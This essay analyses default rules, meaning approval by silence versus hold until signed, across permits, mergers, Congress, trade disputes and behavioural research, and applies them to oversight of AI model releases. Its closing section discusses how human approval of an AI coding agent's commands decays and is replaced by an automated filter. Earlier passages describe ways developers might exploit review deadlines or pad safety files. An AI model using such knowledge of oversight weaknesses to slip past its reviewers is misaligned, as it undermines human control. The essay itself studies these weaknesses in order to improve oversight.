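In 2001 the European Court of Justice ruled against Belgium because its regions allowed tacit permits for activities such as waste disposal, for which EU environmental law required a prior assessment. An authority that had to examine each application individually could not meet that duty by staying silent. The same reasoning would apply to an AI law that required a safety evaluation before a model's release but approved the model automatically if nobody carried one out. The drafters would have to say which provision prevails.

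A tacit permit also comes with no written reasons for neighbours and courts to examine. French law partly compensates by letting the authority withdraw an unlawful approval within four months, though the applicant may already have started building. In Spain, a late decision can only confirm an approval obtained through silence, so an authority that finds a legal flaw must annul the approval through a separate procedure.

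Under American rules for mobile-phone masts, the default depends on the size of the project. A 2014 Federal Communications Commission rule gives a local authority 60 days to decide on a modest change to an existing mast. If the authority misses that deadline, the company gets its permit as soon as it notifies the authority in writing that the time is up. For a new mast, the authority generally has 150 days. If it misses that deadline, the mast remains unapproved and the company has to go to court.

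Under the mast rules, an authority can pause the 60-day review only if it tells the company in writing, within the first 30 days, which documents are missing. It cannot use later notices to ask for anything it left out of the first. These limits would have prevented both the last-minute letter and the repeated new requests, and lawmakers could fairly easily copy them for routine AI updates. They suit a new frontier model less well, because the evaluator may not be able to name the missing tests that early.

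### Refusing before time runs out

An overseer who needs more time but cannot delay the deadline can still refuse. In December 2011 Congress gave President Obama 60 days to decide on the Keystone XL oil pipeline from Canada, with the permit taking effect automatically if he did not. He refused it in January 2012, saying the deadline had left no time for a full assessment. The threat of automatic approval had led to a quick refusal instead of the approval its supporters wanted. The company applied again that May, and the project then waited for years.

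Refusals made to beat the clock are hard to count, because officials have no reason to record that motive. Companies that make chemicals in small quantities can apply to EPA for an exemption with a 30-day review, and until the 2024 rule they did not need EPA's approval to start. EPA denied none of the exemption requests it completed in fiscal 2019 and 39% of those it completed in fiscal 2022. Some of those denials may have been a way to avoid approval by silence, but a stricter policy on risky chemicals would produce the same numbers.

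Courts can push overseers towards refusal by limiting their other options. Under the US Clean Water Act, a state that does not act within a year on a request to certify a federally licensed project loses its power to decide. California and Oregon agreed with the owner of dams on the Klamath River that it would withdraw and resubmit its request every year, which restarted the one-year limit each time for more than a decade. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the states had thereby given up that power. A state that needs more than a year is now safer refusing the request than making such an agreement.

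A duty to give reasons makes hurried refusals harder. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of Roswell, Georgia, which had rejected a phone mast by letter and published its reasons only 26 days later, in the minutes of a meeting. The court held that a city must make its reasons available at essentially the same time as its refusal. Approval by silence should carry the same duty, because otherwise a tired official will find it easier to let an application through by not responding than to refuse it.

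### Mergers that may close but remain open to challenge

US merger law lets companies proceed when regulators fail to act, but it does not treat inaction as approval. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust agencies and usually wait 30 days. If the agencies ask for more information, the wait lasts until 30 days after the companies supply it. The companies may then close the deal if nobody has gone to court to stop it, but the agencies may still sue at any time.

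Merging companies also agree to longer reviews. A buyer can withdraw its notice and refile within two business days, which gives the agency another 30 days at no extra fee to the buyer. Companies accept the delay in the hope of avoiding a much longer investigation. When a surge of filings overwhelmed the Federal Trade Commission in 2021, it sent letters warning companies that their deals were still under investigation and that they would be closing at their own risk.

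The power to sue later is weaker than it sounds. The commission let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and did not sue over the purchase until December 2020, by which time the company had combined the two businesses. In November 2025 a judge ruled for the company, now called Meta, because the commission had not shown that Meta still held a monopoly. Once an AI model is released through a programming interface, the power to act is most useful in the first weeks, before customers have built products on the model.

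The European Commission reviews mergers under a stricter version of the same default. If it misses its deadline, the law treats the merger as cleared, so the Commission takes care to act in time. Companies usually spend weeks or months in informal talks before they submit a notification that officials will accept as complete, so much of the review takes place before the deadline starts to run, as it may at EPA. The Commission can also suspend the deadline if companies fail to supply information.

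### Waymo's expansion in California

Robotaxis show how a default works for an AI system that is already on the road. In January 2024 the robotaxi company Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission for permission to extend its paid service to Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula. Because it was already operating in San Francisco, it used an advice letter, a filing that commission staff can approve without a commissioners' vote.

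Staff have an initial 30 days to deal with an advice letter. Under the commission's general rules, some routine filings count as approved if staff have neither rejected nor suspended them by then. It is less clear whether Waymo's filing could have been approved this way, because transport officials in Los Angeles and San Francisco and local governments on the Peninsula had objected to it. Staff suspended the filing for up to 120 days as the initial period ended in February.

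The suspension was a normal procedural step and lasted less than two weeks, though newspapers reported it as a setback for Waymo. On 1 March staff approved the expansion with immediate effect, in a letter that explained why they had rejected the objections. The local governments still lost, but they had a signed, reasoned decision that they could ask the commissioners to review.

California staff used the same device as EPA and got a better result because they had a published time limit and enough capacity to finish well within it. The risks were also easier to manage than with a chemical or a set of model weights, because officials can take robotaxis off the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did so in October 2023, when it suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

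## Defaults in legislatures and treaty bodies

Legislatures and treaty bodies also need default outcomes, because their members often disagree or never get round to voting. Decades of their votes show that a default changes what people can bargain for, even when the body decides in time.

### The reversion point

Political scientists use the term reversion point for the policy that applies if a proposal fails. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models its effect on public budgets. In the model, an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. The official wants the largest budget that will pass. The law fixes the reversion point in advance, for example at zero or at last year's spending.

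Suppose the voter in the middle would ideally spend $1,000 per pupil and dislikes a budget that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. If rejecting the proposal leaves the schools with $800, this voter will accept anything up to $1,200. If it leaves them with $400, the voter will accept up to $1,600. The superintendent can get a larger budget with the lower reversion point because the voter wants more strongly to avoid it.

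With preferences like these, a proposer can obtain 2m − r when the middle voter's ideal is m and the reversion point r is below m. Once r reaches m, the voter loses nothing by rejecting the proposal, and the superintendent can't get any increase. This leads Romer and Rosenthal to the odd conclusion that voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without their approval, since the schools then have money even if voters reject the proposal.

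Each Oregon school district could raise a set amount without a vote, based on its spending in 1916, and needed voters' approval to raise more. If voters rejected its budget, the district fell back on the set amount, which in many districts was too small to keep the schools open. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971. They estimated that schools could not operate on less than about $211 per pupil. Districts whose fallback amount was just below that level proposed budgets about 14% higher than districts just above it, after allowing for differences such as income. The threat of closure was real, since some Oregon schools had closed for months after voters rejected budgets.

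Voters also seem to have thought the reversion point was worse than it was. They voted as if they did not know about the state's grants, which averaged $229 per pupil and would have lifted nearly every district above the threshold. People's beliefs about what follows a rejection can therefore matter as much as what the law provides.

A comparison between districts can't rule out that some other difference between them explains the result, so a later change in the law gives better evidence. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon guaranteed each district at least its previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the budget that would apply if they voted no.

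The same bargaining could take place over an AI release. Suppose an overseer thinks a model needs eight weeks of testing, and the developer, who wants as little as possible, makes a single offer. If the model can be released untested when they disagree, the developer does not have to offer any testing. If disagreement means a fourteen-week hold, and the overseer minds six weeks too many as much as six too few, the overseer will accept two weeks. If it means a ten-week hold, which is closer to what the overseer wants, the developer will have to offer six.

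A longer hold can therefore weaken an overseer who is under pressure to avoid delay. An overseer who did not mind delay could insist on the full eight weeks. Letting the overseer approve a release on its own conditions can also reduce the developer's advantage, because the model's result depends on one side making a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

### Ten days on the President's desk

Under the US Constitution, a bill can either become law or die if the President does not act on it. A bill that Congress has passed becomes law if the President neither signs it nor returns it within ten days, not counting Sundays. But if Congress has adjourned in the meantime, preventing its return, the bill dies in what is known as a pocket veto (Congressional Research Service, *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes*, 2015).

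The difference follows from what Congress can do next. While Congress is sitting, a President who dislikes a bill has to return it with objections, and two-thirds of each chamber can then pass it anyway. If the bill failed when the President did nothing, the President could avoid that vote by not acting. After Congress adjourns, neither chamber can receive the objections, so the Constitution protects the President's power to object instead. The drawback is that nobody can override a pocket veto, as Louis Fisher (2001) points out in *The Pocket Veto*. James Madison first used one in 1812.

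In *The Pocket Veto Case* (1929), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to an adjournment between two sessions of the same Congress. A bill that reached the President less than ten days before the session ended did not become law, even though the same members would return a few months later. Congress can usually avoid this by sending bills earlier or staying in session.

Timing can also decide the result under an AI rule. A developer who submits a model on 20 December for a 14-day review may be counting on the evaluator's holidays. Drafters could pause the review period while the evaluator's office is closed, or treat silence during a closure as a hold even if silence normally means release.

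### Congress's power to disapprove

For about fifty years, Congress often used the legislative veto, which let an executive decision stand unless Congress objected. Under many laws, a vote of one chamber was enough to cancel the decision. By 1983, Congress had written the veto into nearly 200 laws.

Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his US visa. An immigration judge let him remain, but the law allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such decisions. In December 1975 the House of Representatives overruled six out of 340, including his, without a debate, a recorded vote, or a printed copy of the resolution for members to read. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down this power by seven votes to two, holding that Congress could change a person's legal rights only if both chambers passed a measure and presented it to the President.

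The ruling kept the default but made it much harder to overcome. A majority in one chamber could previously stop a decision, but afterwards Congress needed majorities in both chambers and the President's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Since the President normally oversees the officials who made the decision, getting that signature often means asking the President to overrule their own administration.

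Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send new rules to Congress, and a rule stands unless both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval and it becomes law. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) explains that such a resolution needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where opponents can usually force a bill to win 60 votes. Members must introduce the resolution within 60 legislative days of receiving the rule. Disapproval bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress later authorises one.

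Congress had overturned 42 rules this way by December 2025, according to Ballotpedia (2025). The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute that tracks these resolutions, lists another that became law in April 2026, bringing the total to at least 43. Agencies issue thousands of rules a year, so Congress has disapproved fewer than one in a thousand.

| President | Disapprovals that became law | Disapprovals vetoed |
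|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton (from 1996) | 0 | 0 |
| George W. Bush | 1 | 0 |
| Barack Obama | 0 | 5 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 16 | 1 |
| Joe Biden | 3 | 11 |
| Donald Trump, second term | At least 23 by April 2026 | 0 by December 2025 |

The 60 days start when Congress receives the rule, so a rule that an agency never submits can stay open to challenge for years. The Biden administration banned new mining near Minnesota's Boundary Waters in January 2023 without submitting the ban as a rule, and Congress overturned it more than three years later. Brugger (2026) reports in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* that the Trump administration has been submitting its predecessor's decisions to Congress as rules so that Congress can overturn them. Democrats object that many of these decisions were never rules.

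If an AI law started the review period only when the overseer received a complete file, a developer could not let the period run out in secret. But a developer who left out one document by mistake might never be sure that the review had ended. The overseer could prevent this by confirming in writing when the period starts.

### Arms sales and British regulations

Arms sales show how rarely disapproval succeeds when the President wants to go ahead. The President must notify Congress of a large sale 30 days in advance, or 15 days for NATO members and a few other close allies. Congress can block the sale with a joint resolution, but the President can veto it, and by the end of 2025 Congress had never blocked a sale this way.

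Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale by resolution in 1986, when both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan took the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles out of the package and vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and the sales went ahead.

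Congress has more influence over arms sales than the formal record shows. By custom, the State Department shows planned sales to the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees before it notifies Congress, and it usually waits if one of them objects. Some sales shrink or disappear at this stage, before any vote. But the executive can ignore an objection, as it did in February 2025 when it went ahead with a sale to Israel that the senior Democrat on the House committee opposed. Like OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6, the custom is an informal hold on top of a law that lets the action proceed.

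The United Kingdom uses disapproval for much of its routine lawmaking. Parliament has given ministers powers to make regulations called statutory instruments. Under the negative procedure, an instrument becomes or remains law unless either House votes to annul it, normally within 40 days, not counting long recesses. As of July 2024, the House of Commons had last annulled one in 1979 and the House of Lords in 2000. Members can propose an annulment, but the government controls most of the Commons' time and often does not schedule a debate.

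### Inertia or agreement?

A low disapproval rate could mean that members agree with nearly everything they receive. It could also reflect inertia, where members would object if they had to decide but otherwise do not act. Members may also object but lose because the rules for stopping a decision are too demanding. Officials may also drop proposals they expect members to reject.

In the United States, congressional agreement only partly explains why agency rules stand, because presidents can veto resolutions to overturn them. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* counts 17 disapproval resolutions that passed both chambers but were vetoed. Another 42 had become law by December 2025, so Congress had voted to overturn 59 rules, and vetoes preserved 29% of them. Counting only the overturned rules would wrongly imply that Congress had no objection to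 the 17 preserved by veto.

Disapprovals also cluster after elections. According to the American Action Forum, they usually succeed only when a new president takes office and the same party controls both chambers, because presidents protect their own administrations' rules. In 2025 Congress could still review rules that the Biden administration had issued since mid-August 2024. If Biden's party had won the election, most of the rules that Congress overturned that year would presumably have survived, and Congress would have appeared to consent to them.

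Members may also hesitate to disapprove a rule because doing so bans similar rules, so a member who dislikes one part risks blocking a better version as well. An AI law that barred a developer from resubmitting anything similar to a refused model would give overseers the same reason to hesitate. The power to refuse would be more useful if the developer could fix the problem and apply again.

The British Parliament uses both defaults, which allows a rough test of the effect of inertia. Under the affirmative procedure, which covers more important instruments, an instrument cannot become or remain law unless Parliament approves it. If inertia explained the lack of annulments, the Commons should reject noticeably more instruments when it has to vote, but as of 2024 it had not rejected an affirmative instrument since 1978.

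The comparison is imperfect because ministers can withdraw an instrument that looks likely to lose, and the two procedures cover different subjects. Still, the default seems to have little effect on the result when a governing majority supports its ministers. It does affect scrutiny, because ministers have to find time to debate and defend an affirmative instrument, while most negative instruments pass without debate.

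The REINS Act would make the same change of default in the United States. A rule with large economic effects would lapse unless Congress approved it within about 70 days in session. The House of Representatives has passed the bill several times, but it has stalled in the Senate each time. Congress would have to consider dozens of rules a year, and some would lapse only because it ran out of time, so a low approval rate would be as hard to interpret as the low disapproval rate is now.

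An AI regulator could measure inertia directly by picking some submissions at random and requiring its evaluators to sign a decision on each. Suppose the evaluators object to 1% of models when silence lets a release proceed. If they object to 10% of the randomly picked models, most of their silence on unsafe models comes from not looking closely enough. If they still object to about 1%, requiring a decision on every model would add work without catching many more unsafe ones.

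### From one country's veto to automatic trade rulings

International trade law reversed its default in 1995. Before then, a panel of experts heard disputes between members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), but its ruling took effect only if every member, including the losing country, agreed to adopt it. Losing countries accepted most rulings anyway, partly because they expected to win other cases, but they could block the ones they minded most. The European Community did so in 1993 and 1994, after two panels ruled against its restrictions on imported bananas.

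The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the old system in 1995. Its members must adopt a panel's ruling within 60 days unless a party appeals or every member agrees to reject it. Adoption is practically automatic because rejection requires the winner's agreement too. The United States and four Latin American countries brought a new case over bananas, and in September 1997 the WTO adopted a ruling against the Community. This time the ruling became binding because the loser could no longer block it. Compliance was slow, however, and the parties did not formally end the dispute until 2012.

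The rules left a gap, though, because the WTO cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, and appointing appeal judges still requires every member's agreement. The United States blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 the appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases. A country that loses before a panel can now delay adoption of the ruling indefinitely by appealing. Some members have agreed to use arbitration instead, but no country has to join them.

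The drafters of an AI law could set a default for one stage of a decision and overlook a later stage. Suppose a regulator's order to withdraw a model takes effect unless a tribunal overturns it, but an appeal suspends the order. If nobody has appointed the tribunal's members, any developer can keep its model in use by appealing. The law would also need a default for appeals, such as keeping the order in force until the tribunal rules.

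### When European governments cannot agree on modified crops

The European Union deals with deadlock over genetically modified crops by passing the decision to another body. The European Commission drafts an authorisation after a scientific assessment, and experts from the national governments vote on it. They need a qualified majority to approve or reject the draft, which since 2014 has meant 55% of member states with 65% of the population. They rarely reach one, because some governments are firmly opposed, others are in favour and several abstain. An appeal committee of representatives from the same governments then usually deadlocks too.

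Under rules from 1999, the Commission had to adopt its own draft if the member states could not decide. Since 2011 the general rules have allowed but not required it to do so, so a deadlock no longer leads automatically to approval. The Commission has continued to authorise most modified crops for import as food and animal feed, arguing that the law on those products obliges it to decide. By its own count, it had to adopt 40 measures on modified crops and other sensitive products in 2015 and 2016 without a clear position from the member states.

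Handing over a decision does not guarantee that anybody will make it. The seed company Pioneer asked in 2001 for permission to grow a maize called 1507 in Europe. In 2013 an EU court found that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. Governments voted the following February, still under the older rules. Nineteen of the 28 opposed the maize and five supported it, but the opponents fell short of a qualified majority. The Commission said it was obliged to authorise the crop, but a decade later it still had not done so.

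Governments also have less reason to decide when they know that someone else will. A minister who abstains can avoid offending either farmers or environmental groups and then blame Brussels for the result. In 2017 the Commission proposed publishing each government's vote and not counting abstentions in the appeal committee, but the proposal stalled.

If a board deadlocks on an AI release, it could pass the decision to a named official, who would sign it, so that silence would not count as a yes or a no. The official would have to decide by a deadline and publish reasons. Board members should have to record their votes, so that they could not avoid an unpopular choice by leaving it to the official.

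### How far the comparison with AI goes

Congress often fails to disapprove a decision because it needs the President's agreement to overturn the work of the President's own officials. This problem applies fairly directly to AI. A company would reproduce it if its safety committee could stop a launch only with the consent of the chief executive who ordered it. The committee might object to many launches but stop very few, and outsiders would see a record of near-perfect agreement.

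The reasons for silence apply less well to legislators, who represent interests as well as judge risk. Two ministers may accept the same scientific assessment of a maize variety and vote differently because one answers to farmers and the other to organic growers. More tests would not resolve their disagreement. But if two AI evaluators disagree about whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, another fortnight of testing might settle it. Extra time is therefore more useful to a technical panel than to a legislature, where a long deadlock may simply reflect a divided public.

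Some AI overseers will be closer to legislators than to independent testers. Directors appointed by investors may judge a launch partly by its earnings, and governments in an international AI body would represent their own industries. A split in such a body is weaker evidence about the model's safety than a split among testers, so a regulator should ask what the members disagree about before treating their deadlock as a warning.

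Legislatures can also repeal a bad regulation the following year, whereas published weights have no equivalent of repeal.

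## Status quo bias in the people who sign off

A member of Congress who lets a rule stand may lack the votes to overturn it. A safety officer who can stop a launch alone may still leave the default outcome in place just because it is the default. Psychologists and economists have studied this tendency since the 1980s, mostly in people choosing pensions, insurance or investments.

### Bias, caution and advice

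Status quo bias is the tendency to stick with the default, meaning whatever happens if one does nothing, more than its merits justify. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from inaction as less bad than equal harm from action. Both are hard to spot from outside because people also have good reasons to leave a default alone.

An officer could leave a model on hold for a month without any status quo bias, and an outsider would see the same delay as if the officer were biased. The officer may be waiting for test results that could reveal a danger, which is rational caution when a release can't be undone. Approving the model may take a week of paperwork, which is a switching cost. Or the officer may reason that legislators chose a hold because such models are often dangerous, and so treat the default as advice.

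Researchers try to isolate status quo bias by offering similar groups of people the same options and changing only which one takes effect if they do nothing. If switching takes no effort or money and people learn nothing about the options from the default, any difference between the groups' choices is bias.

### What the experiments found

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about hypothetical decisions. In one, the students acted for a highway safety commission that was dividing its budget between safer cars and safer roads. When the question listed four splits without calling any of them the current budget, 18% of students chose to spend 70% on cars. That share rose to 52% when the question described this split as the current budget, and fell to 16% when it described a different split as the current one.

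Across all such questions, if a share x of students chose an option when none was presented as the status quo, about 0.17 + 0.83x chose it when it was the status quo, and 0.83x chose it when another option was. An option that half the students would otherwise choose therefore rose to about 59%, and one that a tenth would choose rose to about 25%. Being the status quo helped unpopular options most, and it mattered less to people with strong preferences.

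Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, put two of the questions to 311 Americans recruited online, and later put those two and two more to another 316. They found the bias in choices about the highway budget, investments and academic jobs, but little of it when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered. They suggest that people may have imagined costs and risks in changing jobs that were not in the question, whereas changing a car's colour only requires telling the dealer. Samuelson and Zeckhauser similarly concede that a student might have kept the highway budget because they assumed somebody had set it for a good reason. Part of the measured bias may therefore be ordinary caution.

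People also stick with the status quo in real choices. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that 9.8% of Harvard employees who first chose a health plan in 1986 picked the university's traditional insurance, compared with 31% of longer-serving staff. Older people liked that plan more, but within each age group the long-serving staff were at least twice as likely to have it. Only about 3% of employees changed plans in a typical year. But when the same insurer introduced a cheaper version, about 5% moved to it in one year, perhaps because they could keep their doctors.

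Pensions are the standard example of a default with money at stake. When an American company began to enrol new employees automatically, 86% of them took part, compared with 50% when they had to sign up, according to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021). Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, who studied the company in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. The long-run effect is smaller than the jump in enrolment suggests. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues examined nine natural experiments. After allowing for people who change jobs, withdraw their savings or opt out of automatic increases, they estimate that automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6% of income.

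Defaults also affect how many people agree to donate their organs. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. Changing the answer took one mouse click. When donation was the default, 82% agreed, compared with 42% when the default was not to donate. With no default, 79% agreed, so most of the difference came from people who would have said yes if they had been made to choose. Across the European countries they compared, an average of 98% of people counted as consenting in the seven that presumed consent, and about 15% in the four that did not.

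However, registering more donors does not guarantee more transplants, because relatives can object and hospitals need surgeons and a way to find recipients. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, followed five countries that switched to presumed consent, including Argentina, Sweden and Wales. After allowing for existing trends, they found no increase in the number of people whose organs doctors removed for transplant after death. An earlier review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), was more favourable to presumed consent but treated it as one factor among many and recommended investing in hospitals. Holding AI models by default has the same limitation, since it can guarantee that no model is released without sign-off but cannot supply the people to test them.

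*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, a default shifted choices by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, roughly 63% would pick an option when it is the default, compared with 37% when the other option is. The effect varied a great deal and was larger when people could take the default as a recommendation.

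That average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find large effects. In 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed a bigger collection of experiments on nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. Correcting for publication bias cut the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. The corrected evidence was too weak to settle whether changes to the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults, had any effect on average. Some individual default effects, such as the one on pension enrolment, are too large and too well documented to be explained by publication bias, but 0.68 is not a reliable forecast of the effect in a new setting.

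### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested omission bias in 1990 with an imaginary flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but might itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept for their own child. Anyone who only wanted the child to survive should have accepted any rate below 10. Many people set a lower limit, averaging about 5. At that limit, they would refuse some vaccines that nearly halved the child's risk of death. The results were similar when people imagined setting policy for a large number of children. Some said they would be more responsible for a death from the vaccine than for one from the flu.

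Under hold by default, status quo bias works against release, since an overseer has to act to release the model. Under proceed by default, its effect is less obvious, because doing nothing leads to change, and an overseer who dislikes change might object. Ritov and Baron found in 1992 that people preferred inaction even when inaction brought about the change. On that evidence, omission bias would make overseers slower to stop a release under proceed by default and slower to permit one under hold by default.

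### Do professionals behave differently?

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, who had little to lose and knew little about the subject. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger outside the laboratory, even though an expert committee should have firmer opinions, which ought to weaken it. Real officials have past decisions to defend and colleagues to consider. They may also fail to notice that there is a decision to make, whereas the questionnaire always listed the alternatives. If deployment proceeds by default, an evaluator who receives forty notifications a month could easily overlook the one that needed an objection.

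Doctors respond to defaults. In 2014, the University of Pennsylvania's health system changed its prescribing software so that patients got the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box. Mitesh Patel and colleagues reported that the generic share rose from 75% to 98%. But presumably few of the doctors felt strongly about brand names. The effect was smaller when two emergency departments set their software to suggest ten opioid tablets, where doctors had more reason to disagree about the quantity. The share of prescriptions for exactly ten tablets rose from 21% to 43%, so most prescriptions were still for another number.

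A well-known study of eight Israeli judges by Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) seems to show a much larger effect. Across 1,112 rulings, mostly on requests for parole, the judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate recovered after a meal break. Danziger attributed the drop to tired judges falling back on the status quo, which was to keep the prisoner in jail.

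Critics have proposed explanations other than mental fatigue. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that prisoners without lawyers, who rarely succeed, usually came last before a break. Danziger's team replied that the pattern survived when they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers. Andreas Glöckner then showed in simulations that sensible planning could produce much of the drop, because favourable rulings take longer and a judge may avoid starting a long case just before lunch. The order of cases was never random, so the study cannot show how much of the decline was due to fatigue, and it is poor evidence that an AI committee will refuse more deployments as the morning goes on.

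None of this research tested a committee deciding on a rare, important release with weeks of evidence to review. A doctor writes many prescriptions a day, each in seconds, so the evidence from professionals is most relevant to routine model updates. For a major launch, the overseer's worries about blame may matter more than inertia.

### Who gets the blame

If deployment is held by default, someone has to sign for each release, so a harmful one can be traced to the person who approved it. If deployment proceeds by default, there may be no such person, because the overseers only let a deadline pass. Supporters of signatures hope that a named signer will be more careful, but the signer might instead become timid and hold back safe models, or sign as a formality because refusing would be more awkward.

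An officer could make opposite decisions on the same evidence depending on the default, as some invented figures show. Suppose the officer rates the blame for signing a harmful release at 100, for letting one through in silence at 30, and for holding back a safe model at 3. Let p be the chance that the model is unsafe. Under hold by default, an officer who cares only about blame will sign if 100p is less than 3(1 − p), which means a risk below 2.9%. Under proceed by default, the officer will object only if 30p is more than 3(1 − p), which means a risk above 9.1%. A model with a 5% risk would therefore be held under hold by default and released under proceed by default.

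The blame for delay matters just as much. If the chief executive has promised investors a launch date, holding back a safe model might bring the officer 20 units of blame instead of 3. The officer will then sign at any risk below 16.7%, and the signature does little to protect the public. A government official with no stake in the launch is more likely to err by holding back a safe model.

The experiment closest to a release decision suggests that accountability can make people more timid, but also somewhat more careful. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people whether a drug was acceptable for the US market. People accepted less risk when the drug was not yet on sale and they felt accountable for the decision. When such a drug carried a moderate or high risk, accountable people were also more likely to delay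 the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more lives than it would take. They also thought about the problem in more complex ways.

Tetlock and Boettger compared drugs on and off the market. Their result suggests that holding by default will cause delay when signers expect blame, but it does not show how accountable people behave when a drug will go on sale unless they object. A law could change those incentives by naming one overseer for each review and requiring a written explanation if the deadline passes, as Federal Energy Regulatory Commission members must provide after a deadlock. If silence became as blameworthy as a signature, the officer in the example would object at 2.9% instead of 9.1%.

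Whether accountability improves thinking also depends on whom people answer to and when they find out. Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes one of Tetlock's 1983 studies, in which people who had to justify themselves to someone with known political views moved their stated opinions towards that person's and thought no harder. People who did not know the other person's views thought in more complex ways. In a study using a murder trial, accountability helped only if people knew about it before they saw the evidence. A safety officer who reports to an executive known to want the launch is in the same position as the people who knew the other person's views. Telling the officer at the start that an outside panel will question the decision, without naming its members, would come closer to the conditions under which accountability improved thinking.

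Past commitments can also bias the people who sign off. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) distinguish people who respond to accountability by conforming or thinking harder from those who defend a position they have already taken. An officer who approved the last version of a model may read new warnings as criticism of that approval, which is a reason to have someone else review the next version.

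Accountability can even worsen the error of letting irrelevant information weaken a prediction. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that accountable people did this more than others, apparently because they tried to use all the information in front of them. A developer who pads a safety file with harmless results could soften a conscientious reviewer's response to one alarming test. A short summary of the failed tests, written by the evaluator instead of the developer, would make this harder to do.

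### Approving out of habit

Approvals also mean less when people give too many of them. The best recent evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone does not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But many users had also told the program to stop asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

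Anthropic then tested attention directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. An automated filter blocked 89% of the same commands and missed only six of those that people caught.

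The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care about the damage. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to let the filter replace most of the requests. Still, it is hard to explain the fall from 17% to 5% within sessions by the artificial setting alone. Eric Brandwine of Amazon describes the same decline in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* and compares it to the way nurses stop reacting to alarms after weeks of false ones.

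Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have let actions proceed unless the filter blocks them. Actions are no longer held by default, but human silence doesn't count as consent, because the filter checks each action before it runs. If the filter blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

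A model release is more like a plan than a single command. Claude Code asks users to approve plans as well as single commands, and they reject 39% of the plans. We can't tell from this figure whether they reject the right ones, but it suggests that people engage more when a decision is infrequent and covers something they care about. An AI law that required a signature for every minor update would tire the people who sign off and leave them less attentive to major releases.

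Reviewers increasingly also see an AI system's opinion, and they do not always defer to it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to check whether courts should rule against defendants who had not responded. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and on most requirements people and the assistant together did better than either alone. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions after receiving algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases.

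Deference can also depend on the direction of the error. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work with a wrong grade. Teachers corrected overly generous grades about equally often whether they thought a colleague or an AI system had given them. They were less likely to correct an overly harsh grade if they thought it came from AI, and the teachers most confident with technology deferred the most. If overseers behave the same way, they will correct an AI evaluator more readily when it is wrongly lenient than when it is wrongly strict. That would protect the public from some false releases but lead to more false holds.

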